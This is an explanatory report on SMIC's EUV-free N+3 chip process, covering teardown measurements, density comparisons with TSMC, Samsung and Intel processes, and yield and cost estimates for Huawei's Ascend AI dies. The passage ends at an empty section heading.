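# SMIC's N+3 chip process and what it means for Huawei's Ascend AI chips

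## How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

N+3 is the most advanced manufacturing process of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. A foundry makes chips that other companies design. The best-known N+3 customer is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, which put the first known N+3 chip into a phone in November 2025. SMIC's leading rivals print their best chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC runs N+3 without them.

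SMIC is the world's third-largest foundry by revenue. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its sales for the second quarter of 2026 at more than $3 billion and its market share at 5.4%, behind Samsung at 5.9% and Taiwan's TSMC at 72.5%.

Huawei designs its chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists HiSilicon's main lines as Kirin processors for smartphones, Kunpeng processors for servers, Ascend accelerators for AI, and networking chips. Most public evidence about SMIC's processes comes from Kirin, because anyone can buy a Huawei phone, take out the chip and slice it open. Ascend chips, which train and run AI models, are much larger than Kirin chips.

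### What a node name measures

Foundries name each generation of their process, or node, with a length such as "7nm" or "5nm". The number was once a physical measurement. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* traces it to two dimensions that were nearly equal through the 1970s and 1980s. One was the length of the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. The other was the half-pitch of the metal wiring, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Engineers cut both by about 30% per generation, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and let twice as many fit on a chip.

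Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the mid-1990s. Transistors at the "130nm" node had 70 nm gates. By 2011 Intel's "22nm" process had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch and 8 nm-wide fins (the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current). Chipmakers kept using smaller numbers to name new processes. McLellan (2015), in *Where Does 5 Really Mean 30?*, asked what measures 5 nm on a 5nm process and answered "nothing". The wiring on the 5nm test chip he described had pitches of 24 to 36 nm.

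Pitches make a better yardstick. Moore's candidates are the contacted gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch; their product approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. An industry roadmap he cites gives 48 nm and 36 nm for a 5nm chip. Transistor density takes in more of the layout. In 2017 Mark Bohr of Intel proposed measuring it on two common circuits, a small logic gate (NAND) and a larger storage circuit (a scan flip-flop). Ahmad and Wagner use his method with these weights:

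density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

The result comes in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²).

SMIC calls these processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, counting steps from an earlier generation instead of using nanometres. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) notes that no official SMIC roadmap mentions a 5nm or 6nm process. The terms "7nm-class" and "5nm-class" come from outsiders.

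### The limit of a single exposure

A chip grows layer by layer on a silicon wafer. For each layer a lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask, a plate that works like a stencil, onto a light-sensitive film. A developer washes away part of the film, and an etch carves the remaining pattern into the material beneath. The finest pattern that one exposure can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market, gives as a formula for the smallest printable feature. In a dense row of equal lines and gaps that feature is the half-pitch:

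half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the film, the illumination and the mask design. It cannot physically go below 0.25, because the lens would no longer collect the light that carries the pattern, and the lines would blur into an even grey.

SMIC prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nm. The best DUV machines hold a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, a technique called immersion, which allows a larger aperture. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives 1.35 as the highest in its DUV range. With k1 at 0.28, about as low as a factory can hold it, the formula gives:

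0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

The pitch is twice the 40 nm half-pitch, or 80 nm, which McLellan also gives as the practical limit of one exposure. Lowering k1 to its physical limit of 0.25 would reduce the pitch only to about 71 nm.

The remaining option is to use light with a shorter wavelength. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of DUV's. TSMC did not publish the wire pitch of its 5nm process, but the chip analyst Dick James collected estimates of 28 to 30 nm. To print a 30 nm pitch in one exposure, a DUV machine would need a k1 of 0.10, which is optically impossible. An EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33, the standard model at the time, needs about 0.37.

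### Doubling and quadrupling the lines

A foundry without EUV has to build such a layer in several passes, which is called multipatterning. The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks and prints the second set of lines in the gaps of the first. In theory this reduces an 80 nm pitch to 40 nm, but the second mask never aligns perfectly with the first, and McLellan estimates that the misalignment adds about 10 nm.

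Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this error, because the first set of lines fixes the position of the second. For a final pitch of 40 nm the steps run as follows:

1. The foundry prints lines at an 80 nm pitch and trims them to a width of 20 nm. These lines are temporary cores.
2. It coats the wafer with a film 20 nm thick, which covers the tops and sides of the cores and the floor between them.
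3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from every flat surface. Only the film on the sides of the cores remains, as thin walls or "spacers".
4. It removes the cores with a chemistry that spares the film. Every core leaves two spacers behind, and the spacers now stand 40 nm apart.
5. It etches the spacer pattern into the layer beneath.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) adds a second round of spacer patterning. The foundry transfers the spacer pattern into a layer below, where it forms new cores, then repeats the coating, etching and core removal with thinner films. The 80 nm pitch becomes 40 nm after the first round and 20 nm after the second. In practice, factories use a somewhat larger final pitch because every step needs some margin for error.

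*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes one laboratory run of the whole sequence. The researchers started with immersion-printed lines at a 90 nm pitch, 40 nm wide with 50 nm gaps. They deposited silicon dioxide spacers by atomic layer deposition, opened them with a fluorine-based plasma and removed the cores with an oxygen plasma. Then they added a second set of spacers and removed the second cores with a chlorine-based plasma. Quadruple patterning divides the 90 nm pitch by four, to 22.5 nm. The silicon fins were 7 nm wide at the top, with a variation of only 0.6 nm. However, the edges still deviated by about 2.2 nm after the second round, while Semiconductor Digest gives a target of under 1 nm for fins of this kind.

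Ahmad and Wagner infer that N+3 uses SAQP for the fins and the lowest wiring layer, at pitches near 32 nm, and SADP for the next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm. With SAQP, a 32 nm pitch starts from printed lines 128 nm apart, which an immersion machine can print easily. With SADP, a 38 nm pitch starts from lines 76 nm apart, which requires a k1 of 0.27, close to the lower limit. The SADP layers are therefore the most demanding optically, while the difficulty with SAQP is controlling its many steps.

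### What each round costs

Self-alignment introduces its own error, an uneven line spacing called pitch walk. If the 20 nm core in the example above comes out at 22 nm, removing it leaves a 22 nm gap, and the gap on the other side shrinks to 18 nm. The finished lines are then alternately 42 and 38 nm apart, measured center to center. According to Semiconductor Digest, pitch walk produces lines of different widths and can also make the next etch uneven. In SAQP, errors in the first core and in both films all affect the final spacing.

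This patterning also needs extra masks. Film wraps around the end of each core, so the spacers form long closed loops, but a circuit needs wires that start and stop. The extra masks cut the loops or block parts of them. In *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, the lithography blogger chentfred counts three masks for a wiring layer: one to print the cores, one to cut the first spacers and one to block unwanted wire. In the worst case, chentfred counts four.

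Those later masks have to line up with what is already on the wafer. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, the ASML machine that China may still buy has an alignment accuracy, or overlay, of 1.6 nm. ASML's latest DUV model gets below 1 nm, but ASML cannot sell it in China. An error of 1.6 nm is a tenth of the width of a 16 nm wire. If two masks each align to the same earlier layer with independent errors of 1.6 nm, the typical error between them is about 2.3 nm, the square root of 1.6² + 1.6².

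Chip designers lose some freedom as well. McLellan points out that SAQP with cut masks allows only straight parallel lines. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, describes a patent application that SMIC first filed in October 2024 for combining SAQP with the older two-mask method to make layouts more flexible.

TSMC's move to EUV gives some idea of how much extra patterning is needed without it. Draper (2020), in *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform Featuring EUV*, reports from TSMC's conference paper that one EUV mask replaced five immersion masks in the wiring, with a sharper pattern, a shorter production cycle and fewer defects. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* estimates 75 to 80 masks for the whole 5nm process, against 90 to 95 for TSMC's 7nm and 110 or more for a 5nm process without EUV. An EUV machine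 processes 175 wafers an hour and an immersion machine 300, but needing five passes per wafer cuts the immersion machine's effective rate to 60, not counting the time for coating, etching and cleaning between passes.

TSMC, Samsung and Intel had all adopted EUV by the 5nm generation, though it was not strictly necessary. In 2015, the design-software company Cadence and the Belgian research centre imec produced a 5nm test chip in both EUV and SAQP versions. EUV made the process simpler, with fewer chances for error. Staying with DUV therefore mainly raises SMIC's costs and lowers its yield, the share of chips that work.

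### From TSMC to N+3

Huawei had access to EUV through TSMC until late 2020, when export controls ended it. Ahmad and Wagner write that Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers. It was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first on TSMC's 5nm process. Huawei's flagship phones then used processors from the American company Qualcomm, which the controls restricted to 4G versions.

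In 2022, SMIC was shipping chips on N+1, its first 7nm-class process. N+2 appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, which brought Huawei back to chips of its own design. Huawei stayed on N+2 for the later Kirin 9010 and 9020. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* attributes SMIC's progress to equipment bought before 2022, along with some Chinese tools.

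Huawei released the Kirin 9030 with the Mate 80 phones in November 2025, after months of speculation that it had a 5nm chip, a 6nm chip or an improved N+2. On 11 December, TechInsights identified the process as N+3, which it described as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology. Huawei has since launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Li and Ma (2026), in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, date to September 2026. The chip stacks two pieces of silicon. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports an interpretation of the chip photographs in which the logic is made on N+3 and the memory on N+2.

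Observers still disagree about whether N+3 should be called 5nm, given that TechInsights found it much less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. They also disagree about whether SMIC can use it to make enough working chips of the size an Ascend accelerator needs, at a price Huawei can afford. Even with good yields, the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the logic in an AI chip, may limit Ascend output.

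## Is N+3 a 5nm process? What the teardowns measured

"5nm" no longer measures any part of a chip, so calling N+3 a 5nm process can only mean that it compares with the processes TSMC and Samsung sell under that name. By the published measurements, N+3 falls short of both. It packs transistors slightly more tightly than TSMC's N6, a refined 7nm process, but TSMC's 5nm process is about a fifth denser than N+3. Still, people had real reasons for using the label.

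### The case for the label

The best argument for calling N+3 a 5nm process is its wiring. Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 32.5 nm in its lowest wiring layer, tighter than the 36 nm in Moore's roadmap figures for a 5nm chip. N+3's gate pitch, at 57 nm, is looser than the roadmap's, but the product of its two pitches is 1,853 nm², only 7% above the roadmap's 1,728 nm², so N+3 nearly qualifies as 5nm by that measure.

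Like TSMC's 5nm family, N+3 fits three lines of the second wiring layer into the width of two gates, which gives designers more freedom to route signals inside a cell. TSMC has used this 3:2 ratio only on its first EUV process, its 5nm family and its first 3nm process.

Even TechInsights, the main source of the opposite view, has used similar language. Its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) describes N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". The article gives no speed or power measurements to support this, and "approaching" is vague.

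### The Kirin X90 and TechInsights' verdict

Several outlets had already mistaken an earlier Huawei processor, the Kirin X90, for SMIC's first 5nm chip when Huawei launched laptops with it in May 2025. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* presented it as a 5nm chip made without EUV. Ganti (2025), in *Huawei's newest Kirin X90 chip allegedly manufactured on new SMIC 5 nm*, repeated an analyst's figure of 3,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield, but advised readers to wait for a teardown.

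Within a month, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) identified the chip's process as N+2, which Huawei had used in phones since 2023. TechInsights inferred that SMIC probably could not yet make a 5nm equivalent at scale. In the article, TechInsights used the label "5nm (N+3)" for the missing process, so N+3 was called 5nm before anyone had measured an N+3 chip.

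Measurements changed how N+3 was described. According to Reuters' *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* (2025), TechInsights' report of 8 December called N+3 a "scaled extension" of N+2 and "substantially less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Tom's Hardware attributes the analysis to Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights and adds that SemiAnalysis also placed N+3 between 7nm and 5nm. TechInsights provides the gate densities behind its conclusion only to paying subscribers, so other people couldn't check it until June 2026, when SemiAnalysis published its own figures for N+3's dimensions.

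### How SemiAnalysis measured the chip

SemiAnalysis had just opened a teardown laboratory in Oregon to compete with TechInsights. It cut thin slices from a Kirin 9030 and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a slice and can resolve features a few nanometres across. It cut in two perpendicular directions because wiring layers alternate in direction, so each cut shows only half of them end-on.

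For comparison, it did the same to the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. The Kirin covers about 140 mm² and the Helio about 29 mm², but this difference hardly matters for measuring pitches. N6 is a good reference because TSMC developed it by refining an earlier 7nm process, as SMIC did with N+3, but with free access to Western equipment.

Ahmad and Wagner warn that their absolute numbers are approximate because they come from a handful of cuts. The N6 results give some idea of the error. The team measured a fin pitch of 34 nm, compared with the usual 33 nm for TSMC's 7nm family. It also measured about 43 nm in a wiring layer that it lists at 40 nm, probably because the wires in that spot were sparse. One cut, meant to find a different type of logic cell in the Kirin's graphics processor, landed in a neighboring block of memory.

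The table gives the main dimensions. Several N+2 values are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report, and the N6 column describes TSMC's high-density cells. M0, M1 and M2 are the lowest three wiring layers, with M0 closest to the transistors.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
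| M0 pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

N+3 is 5% denser than N6, entirely because its cells are 12 nm shorter. The measurements can be off by a few percent, so it is safer to call the two processes equal in density.

### Where SMIC needs quadruple patterning

The team inferred from the spacing of the finished lines that SMIC used SAQP for the fins and M0. In the processor cores, the fins stand about 32 nm apart, but the gaps between neighbouring pairs alternate between 78 and 88 nm. On its own, that pattern could also come from an unusual scheme with two printed pitches, 120 and 110 nm. But the accidental cut through the memory block showed fins that repeat in a more complicated order, and a single printed pitch of 128 nm, divided by four, explains both areas.

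M0 also shows signs of SAQP. Its wires vary in width from 21.5 to 24 nm in a pattern that fits four groups of lines, and its trenches narrow towards the bottom more visibly than those of M1 and M2. The lower wiring on N6 is spaced widely enough for double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner could not tell from the cross-sections which N6 layers TSMC had printed with EUV.

TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs SMIC's manufacturing sequence, including the pitch of every wiring layer, the dimensions of the vertical connections and the complete set of lithography masks. A full mask list would be better evidence of N+3's complexity than anything inferred from line spacing, but the measured values are available only to customers. Publicly, TechInsights describes only the scope of the analysis and repeats its earlier conclusion that N+3 is meaningfully denser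 than N+2 but still significantly behind commercial 5nm.

### Saving area without shrinking every pitch

N+3's density comes partly from its pitches and partly from how SMIC rearranged its standard cells, the repeated blocks designers use to lay out logic. Engineers call this kind of rearrangement design-technology co-optimization (DTCO), and the team identified three such changes in N+3.

One way to make a cell shorter is to use fewer fins. Early chips with fins had three or four per transistor, while N+3 has two, which reduces the current each transistor can deliver. SMIC seems to recover some of that current by making the fins about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. A taller fin gives the current a wider channel, but tall, thin fins are fragile and harder to make uniformly.

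Another way to make a cell shorter is to move the contact that connects each gate to the wiring. On N6, the contact sits beside the working part of the transistor, on a strip reserved for it. N+3 puts it directly on top of the working part, a technique called contact over active gate, so the strip can shrink. This probably accounts for much of the difference in cell height between the two processes.

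SMIC also narrowed the gap between neighbouring cells. Adjacent cells in a row need an isolating break, which used to take up two gate pitches. N+3 uses a single diffusion break, which takes up one. But this makes a transistor's behaviour depend more on what lies next to it, so the foundry has to control the effect and the design software has to model it accurately.

TSMC's N6 high-density cells also have two fins and single breaks, but TSMC offers a larger three-fin cell too, for signals that have to arrive quickly. The team found only two-fin cells in all three types of processor core on the Kirin. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that SMIC offers fewer cell types because it has fewer customers and its designers have weaker software tools. The team cut the chip in only a few places, so there could be three-fin cells elsewhere. If there are none, Huawei has one less way to speed up its slowest circuits.

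### Working out the density

Gate pitch and cell height each fell by 9.5% from N+2 to N+3. A cell with the same layout therefore shrinks to

(57 / 63) × (228 / 252) ≈ 0.905 × 0.905 ≈ 0.82

of its old area. That is 18% less area per cell, or 22% more transistors in the same space (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22).

Photographs of the whole chip provide a rough check that is independent of the cross-sections. The Kirin's middle-sized processor core is about 22% smaller than its N+2 predecessor, which has almost the same architecture. Ahmad and Wagner attribute most of the reduction to the process and the rest to a tidier layout. Cache memory blocks shrank by 17 to 18%, but SMIC's N+2 memory cells were unusually large for a 7nm process, so some of that reduction is SMIC catching up with other 7nm processes.

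The M0 pitch fell by 19%, twice as much as the cell height. SMIC used part of the reduction to fit an extra wire in each cell. N+3 has five M0 lines between the power rails, where N+2 and N6 have four. Multiplying gate pitch by the tightest metal pitch therefore overstates N+3's density, because SMIC used some of the tighter pitch to improve connections rather than shrink the cell.

Going back to four lines is the obvious next step. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it would cut the cell height by about 15%, and they project a successor, N+4, with a height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm. The same arithmetic gives

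113.4 × (57 × 228) / (54 × 198) ≈ 137.8 MTr/mm²,

which they place level with TSMC's 5nm process and Samsung's SF4. So on their numbers SMIC reaches 5nm density one process after N+3.

N+4 is a projection. To keep the same number of routing tracks in a shorter cell, SMIC would have to tighten M2 from 40 to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. M2 would then need quadruple patterning, as would M1 unless SMIC gave up the 3:2 ratio. The isolation between the two types of transistor in a cell would also have to shrink. Ahmad and Wagner think each step is plausible but expect the steps together to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. For a further process, N+5, they assume that SMIC moves the power wiring and some contacts to the back of the wafer. They estimate that N+5 would reach 163.6 MTr/mm², by a much more expensive route than SMIC's rivals took.

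### Why other density figures disagree

Huawei gives a transistor density of 155 MTr/mm² for the same silicon, which would put N+3 ahead of TSMC's 5nm process. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), by Tingbo He, the head of Huawei's chip research effort, uses that figure as the starting point for a stacked chip that reaches 238 MTr/mm². TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* identifies the 155 MTr/mm² chip as the Kirin 9030 Pro.

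The gap comes from the formula. Huawei divides two transistors by the area of one gate pitch times one cell height:

2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 MTr/mm²

This assumes that every gate position in a row holds a working pair of transistors, but in a real layout the breaks between cells take up some positions. A NAND gate, for example, has four transistors on two gates but occupies three positions including its break, which gives 1.33 transistors per position. Larger circuits lose a smaller share of their positions to breaks. The weighted formula that SemiAnalysis uses gives about 1.47 transistors per position, and using that instead of 2 reduces the figure for the same cells from 154 to 113. Huawei's paper also gives 68% area utilization for its Kirin designs, which would reduce 155 to about 105 across the logic area of an actual chip.

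Comparing 155 with 137.8 is therefore a mistake. On Huawei's formula, a process with the dimensions of the projected N+4 would score 187.

TSMC's 5nm process also has an inflated density figure, 171 MTr/mm². Angstronomics, a semiconductor analysis site, explains that TSMC published no dimensions, so people multiplied the known density of its 7nm process by the improvement TSMC advertised. Angstronomics puts Samsung's 4LPE process at 136.5 MTr/mm² and calls it very slightly less dense than TSMC's 5nm, which agrees well with Ahmad and Wagner. Comparing N+3's 113.4 with 171 makes the gap look more than twice as large as it is.

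SMIC's N+1 process sets a precedent for classifying N+3 by density. SemiWiki questioned whether N+1 was really 7nm, since its gate and wiring pitches matched TSMC's 10nm process and its fins were further apart. It settled on 7nm because of N+1's compact cells, single diffusion breaks and density of 89 MTr/mm². If density can outweigh pitch for N+1, the same should hold for N+3, which would class it with TSMC's N6 despite its tight pitches.

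The newest teardown gives a similar result. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports an analysis by the video channel Geekerwan and rates N+3 roughly one step above other foundries' 6nm-class processes. The article equates N+2 with N6, which seems to overrate N+2, since its dimensions imply about 93 MTr/mm² and N6 has 107.7.

### The comparison with Intel's 18A

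SemiAnalysis headlined its report with the finding that N+3's M0 pitch, at 32.5 nm, is tighter than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes on 18A, its newest process. The measurement is sound, but Ahmad and Wagner themselves call the metric cherry-picked.

18A supports pitches down to 32 nm, but Intel chose a looser one for Panther Lake because the chip relies heavily on larger, faster cells. The looser pitch is easier to print, and it still leaves room for the signal wires Intel needs because 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer. On N+3, the power rails run through M0 itself, as wires 55 nm wide along the edges of each cell, and take up space that signal wires could use.

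M0 pitch is also a poor guide to the whole process because M0 mostly carries signals within a single cell. N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A's high-density cells, and about 31% less dense than the larger cells Intel favours in Panther Lake, if one accepts Ahmad and Wagner's rough equivalence with N+5. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A has gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side and controls it better than it can control a fin.

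### How fast the Kirin 9030 runs

A new process should improve more than density. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs like Android flagships from three years earlier and is even further behind in efficiency. One of Apple's current low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, making it more than five times as efficient. But Apple now uses much newer TSMC processes and designs excellent cores, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the deficit is due to SMIC.

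Apple's older M1 is a more useful comparison. It came out in 2020 on TSMC's 5nm process, and its fast core draws a similar 4.5 W. That core is 57% faster than Huawei's and does 35% more work per clock cycle, so its clock is about 16% higher (1.57 / 1.35 ≈ 1.16). Work per cycle depends mainly on the core's design, although a denser process leaves room for a bigger core. A higher clock at similar power, from a core that also does more per cycle, points to better transistors and wiring. This way of separating design from process is crude, but it suggests that Huawei's design accounts for more of the gap than SMIC's process does, and that N+3 is behind a 5nm process from 2020.

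The change from N+2 brought little extra speed. Ahmad and Wagner put the fastest core's clock at 2.75 GHz, 10% above the Kirin 9020's 2.5 GHz. The Kirin 9020 is also listed at 2.65 GHz, which would make the gain less than 4%.

The smaller cores improved more, by 17% and 14% in integer work per cycle. These gains come from Huawei's core design. The smallest core also used less power, and its integer efficiency rose by 45%. The middle core's power rose faster than its performance, so its integer efficiency fell by 7%. Neither type of core could hold its rated top speed in testing, possibly because of heat, power or stability limits.

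N+3 helped the graphics processor most. Huawei went from four compute units to six and raised the clock by 11%, which in theory makes the processor 67% faster (1.5 × 1.11 ≈ 1.67). In benchmarks it was 70% and 79% faster. Each unit is about 28% smaller, even with new ray-tracing hardware, so the graphics block grew by only about 10%. Graphics work splits easily across many units, so a denser process can speed it up without making the transistors faster.

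## Can N+3 make large AI chips? Yield and cost

SMIC can make phone chips on N+3, but AI chips need much larger dies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) accepts the Kirin 9030 as production-quality but concludes that N+3 "will not be a viable solution for data center AI chips". TechInsights expects the limits of DUV lithography and the newness of the process to cause low yields on large dies. It adds that China might keep developing the process out of national pride, without commercial success.

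Larger dies yield worse on any process. How much worse depends on the defect density, and TechInsights' public summary gives no number for it.

### The yield figures in circulation

Neither SMIC nor Huawei has published a yield for N+3. A teardown can't measure yield, because only chips that passed testing are sold. TechInsights lists "yield implications" among the contents of its paid report on the Kirin 9030, but it can only infer these from a working chip. Several yield figures are in circulation, but all of them predate December 2025, when TechInsights confirmed that N+3 was in production.

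The yield figure of about 30% comes from forecasts. In February 2024, Asia Times quoted chip engineers who thought SMIC might reach 30–40% at 5nm and 50% at 7nm. In spring 2025, Park Yoo-ak of the South Korean brokerage Kiwoom Securities expected SMIC's 5nm yield to be less than a third of TSMC's. The Korean article with his forecast, translated on SemiWiki, puts TSMC's 5nm yield above 90%, and a third of 90% is 30%. The Financial Times had reported the same ratio for SMIC's 7nm chips a year earlier, so Park may have carried it over to 5nm.

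The 20% figure and the accompanying figure of 3,000 wafers a month are even less reliable. Both come from an unnamed analyst cited in mistaken May 2025 reports about the Kirin X90, such as PhoneArena's. The analyst might have had data from N+3 trial production, but there is no way to tell.

The most optimistic yield claim, 60–70%, came from Fixed Focus Digital, a tipster on the Chinese social network Weibo. Wccftech's *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* reported it in July 2025. Another leaker, Jukanlosreve, consulted a source in China and replied that Fixed Focus Digital had made the figure up.

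Newer comments on N+3's yield contain no numbers. In December 2025, Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected "significant yield challenges" from the tight wiring, according to Tom's Hardware. But TechInsights wrote of N+3's "rapid maturity" in its teardown of the Mate 80 Pro Max, which is hard to reconcile with its worry in March about a new process. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) mentions reports that poor yields are reducing SMIC's margins, but these concern 7nm chips. Phone-chip yields of 30% and 70% are both consistent with the public evidence, and they would imply very different yields for large dies.

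### How yield falls as dies grow

The simplest yield model treats fatal defects as specks that land on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Defect density times die area is the average number of fatal defects per die, and the formula gives the share of dies with none.

The research group Epoch AI assumed a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, whose die measures 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². The 9020 is an N+2 chip, but the Kirin 9030 is almost the same size, so the same sum works for N+3. The implied defect density is

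−ln(0.70) / 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 per cm²

and a die of 400 mm² would yield

e^(−0.26 × 4) ≈ 35%.

The table repeats the calculation for other phone-die yields. Huawei used two logic dies of about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, and two of about 400 mm² in its successor, the Ascend 950. A die of 800 mm² is close to the largest a lithography machine can print. The last column shows the number of good dies on a 300 mm wafer, which has room for about 143 whole dies of 400 mm².

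| Assumed yield, phone die (137 mm²) | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% | about 50 |
| 60% | 23% | 8% | 5% | 32 |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 2% | 19 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 20% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1 |

These rows illustrate how sensitive large dies are to defects, and none is an estimate of N+3's real yield. If the phone-die yield dropped from 70% to 30%, SMIC would lose a little over half of its phone chips but more than 90% of its 400 mm² dies.

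The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so several often hit the same die and spare the others. Murphy's model, a common alternative that allows for this, gives 38% instead of 35% at 400 mm² in the top row, and 6% instead of 3% in the 30% row. A low phone yield may also come partly from faults that have little to do with die area, such as a misalignment that ruins a whole region of the wafer. If such faults spoiled 57% of dies of any size, and random defects spoiled 30% of the remaining phone dies, phone dies would still yield 30%, but 400 mm² dies would yield 15%. That is five times the formula's 3%, but still less than half of the 35% in the top row.

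### Getting more from a bad wafer

Huawei has already cut its die size from 665 mm² in the 910C to 400 mm² in the 950. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's logic dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. If the yield for phone chips is 70%, a wafer would give about 14 good dies of 665 mm² or 50 of 400 mm². The smaller dies would therefore provide more than twice as much working silicon per wafer.

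Splitting a chip into smaller dies helps because a defect ruins only the die it lands on. If Huawei made the chip as a single 800 mm² die, 12% would work. If it instead made two 400 mm² dies, tested them before packaging and paired the good ones, it could use 35% of the silicon. Connecting the dies offsets part of this gain. Packaging can also fail, and Epoch AI points out that each failure costs more as the package holds more parts.

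In *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026), TechInsights took a more favourable view of this approach. It expects smaller dies and advanced packaging to give Chinese companies "reasonable yields, large volumes, and commercial viability". This is compatible with the March analysis if that one concerned only dies near the maximum size. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing a version of the Ascend 950 with N+3 logic in the first quarter of 2026, so TechInsights' March verdict on AI chips in general looks too broad.

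Huawei can also sell imperfect dies. An AI chip repeats the same core many times, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slightly slower chip. Nvidia does this routinely. Its H100 die has 144 processor blocks, and the fastest version ships with 132 switched on. If cores fill 60% of a 400 mm² die and Huawei accepts one defect among them, the share of usable dies would rise from 35% to 57% at a phone-die yield of 70%, and from 3% to 9% at a yield of 30%. The second gain is smaller in percentage points because the average die would have 3.5 defects, too many for one spare core to offset. None of the circulating yield claims makes clear whether it includes partly disabled dies.

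Yields usually improve with practice. Engineers learn from each wafer where defects arise, and making phone chips lets SMIC process many wafers while losing little silicon to each defect. Epoch AI makes this argument about Huawei's chip-stacking technique, since Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, but it also applies to N+3. At a 70% yield, ten million phone chips take about 31,000 wafers. By December 2026 Huawei had been selling N+3 phones for a year, so the newness of the process, which TechInsights cited in March, matters less now. But experience won't remove the extra patterning steps.

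### What multipatterning adds to the cost

Each extra mask adds a one-off cost to a chip design. AI chips spread that cost over far fewer units than phone chips, which are made in the millions. AnandTech's estimates for a generic 5nm process imply that it needs at least 30 more masks without EUV than with it.

Every extra pass also takes machine time that SMIC could have used for another wafer, and export controls make the machines hard to replace. Extra passes can spoil dies too, and small losses compound over many steps. If each of 30 extra passes spoiled 1% of the dies, only 74% would survive.

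Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 is less mature and more expensive than TSMC's N6. The engineers in Asia Times thought a 5nm chip made with DUV could cost several times as much as one made with EUV. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president, also expected it to be very expensive. None of them published a cost model, so "several times" is an expert guess.

### Where the 40–50% premium comes from

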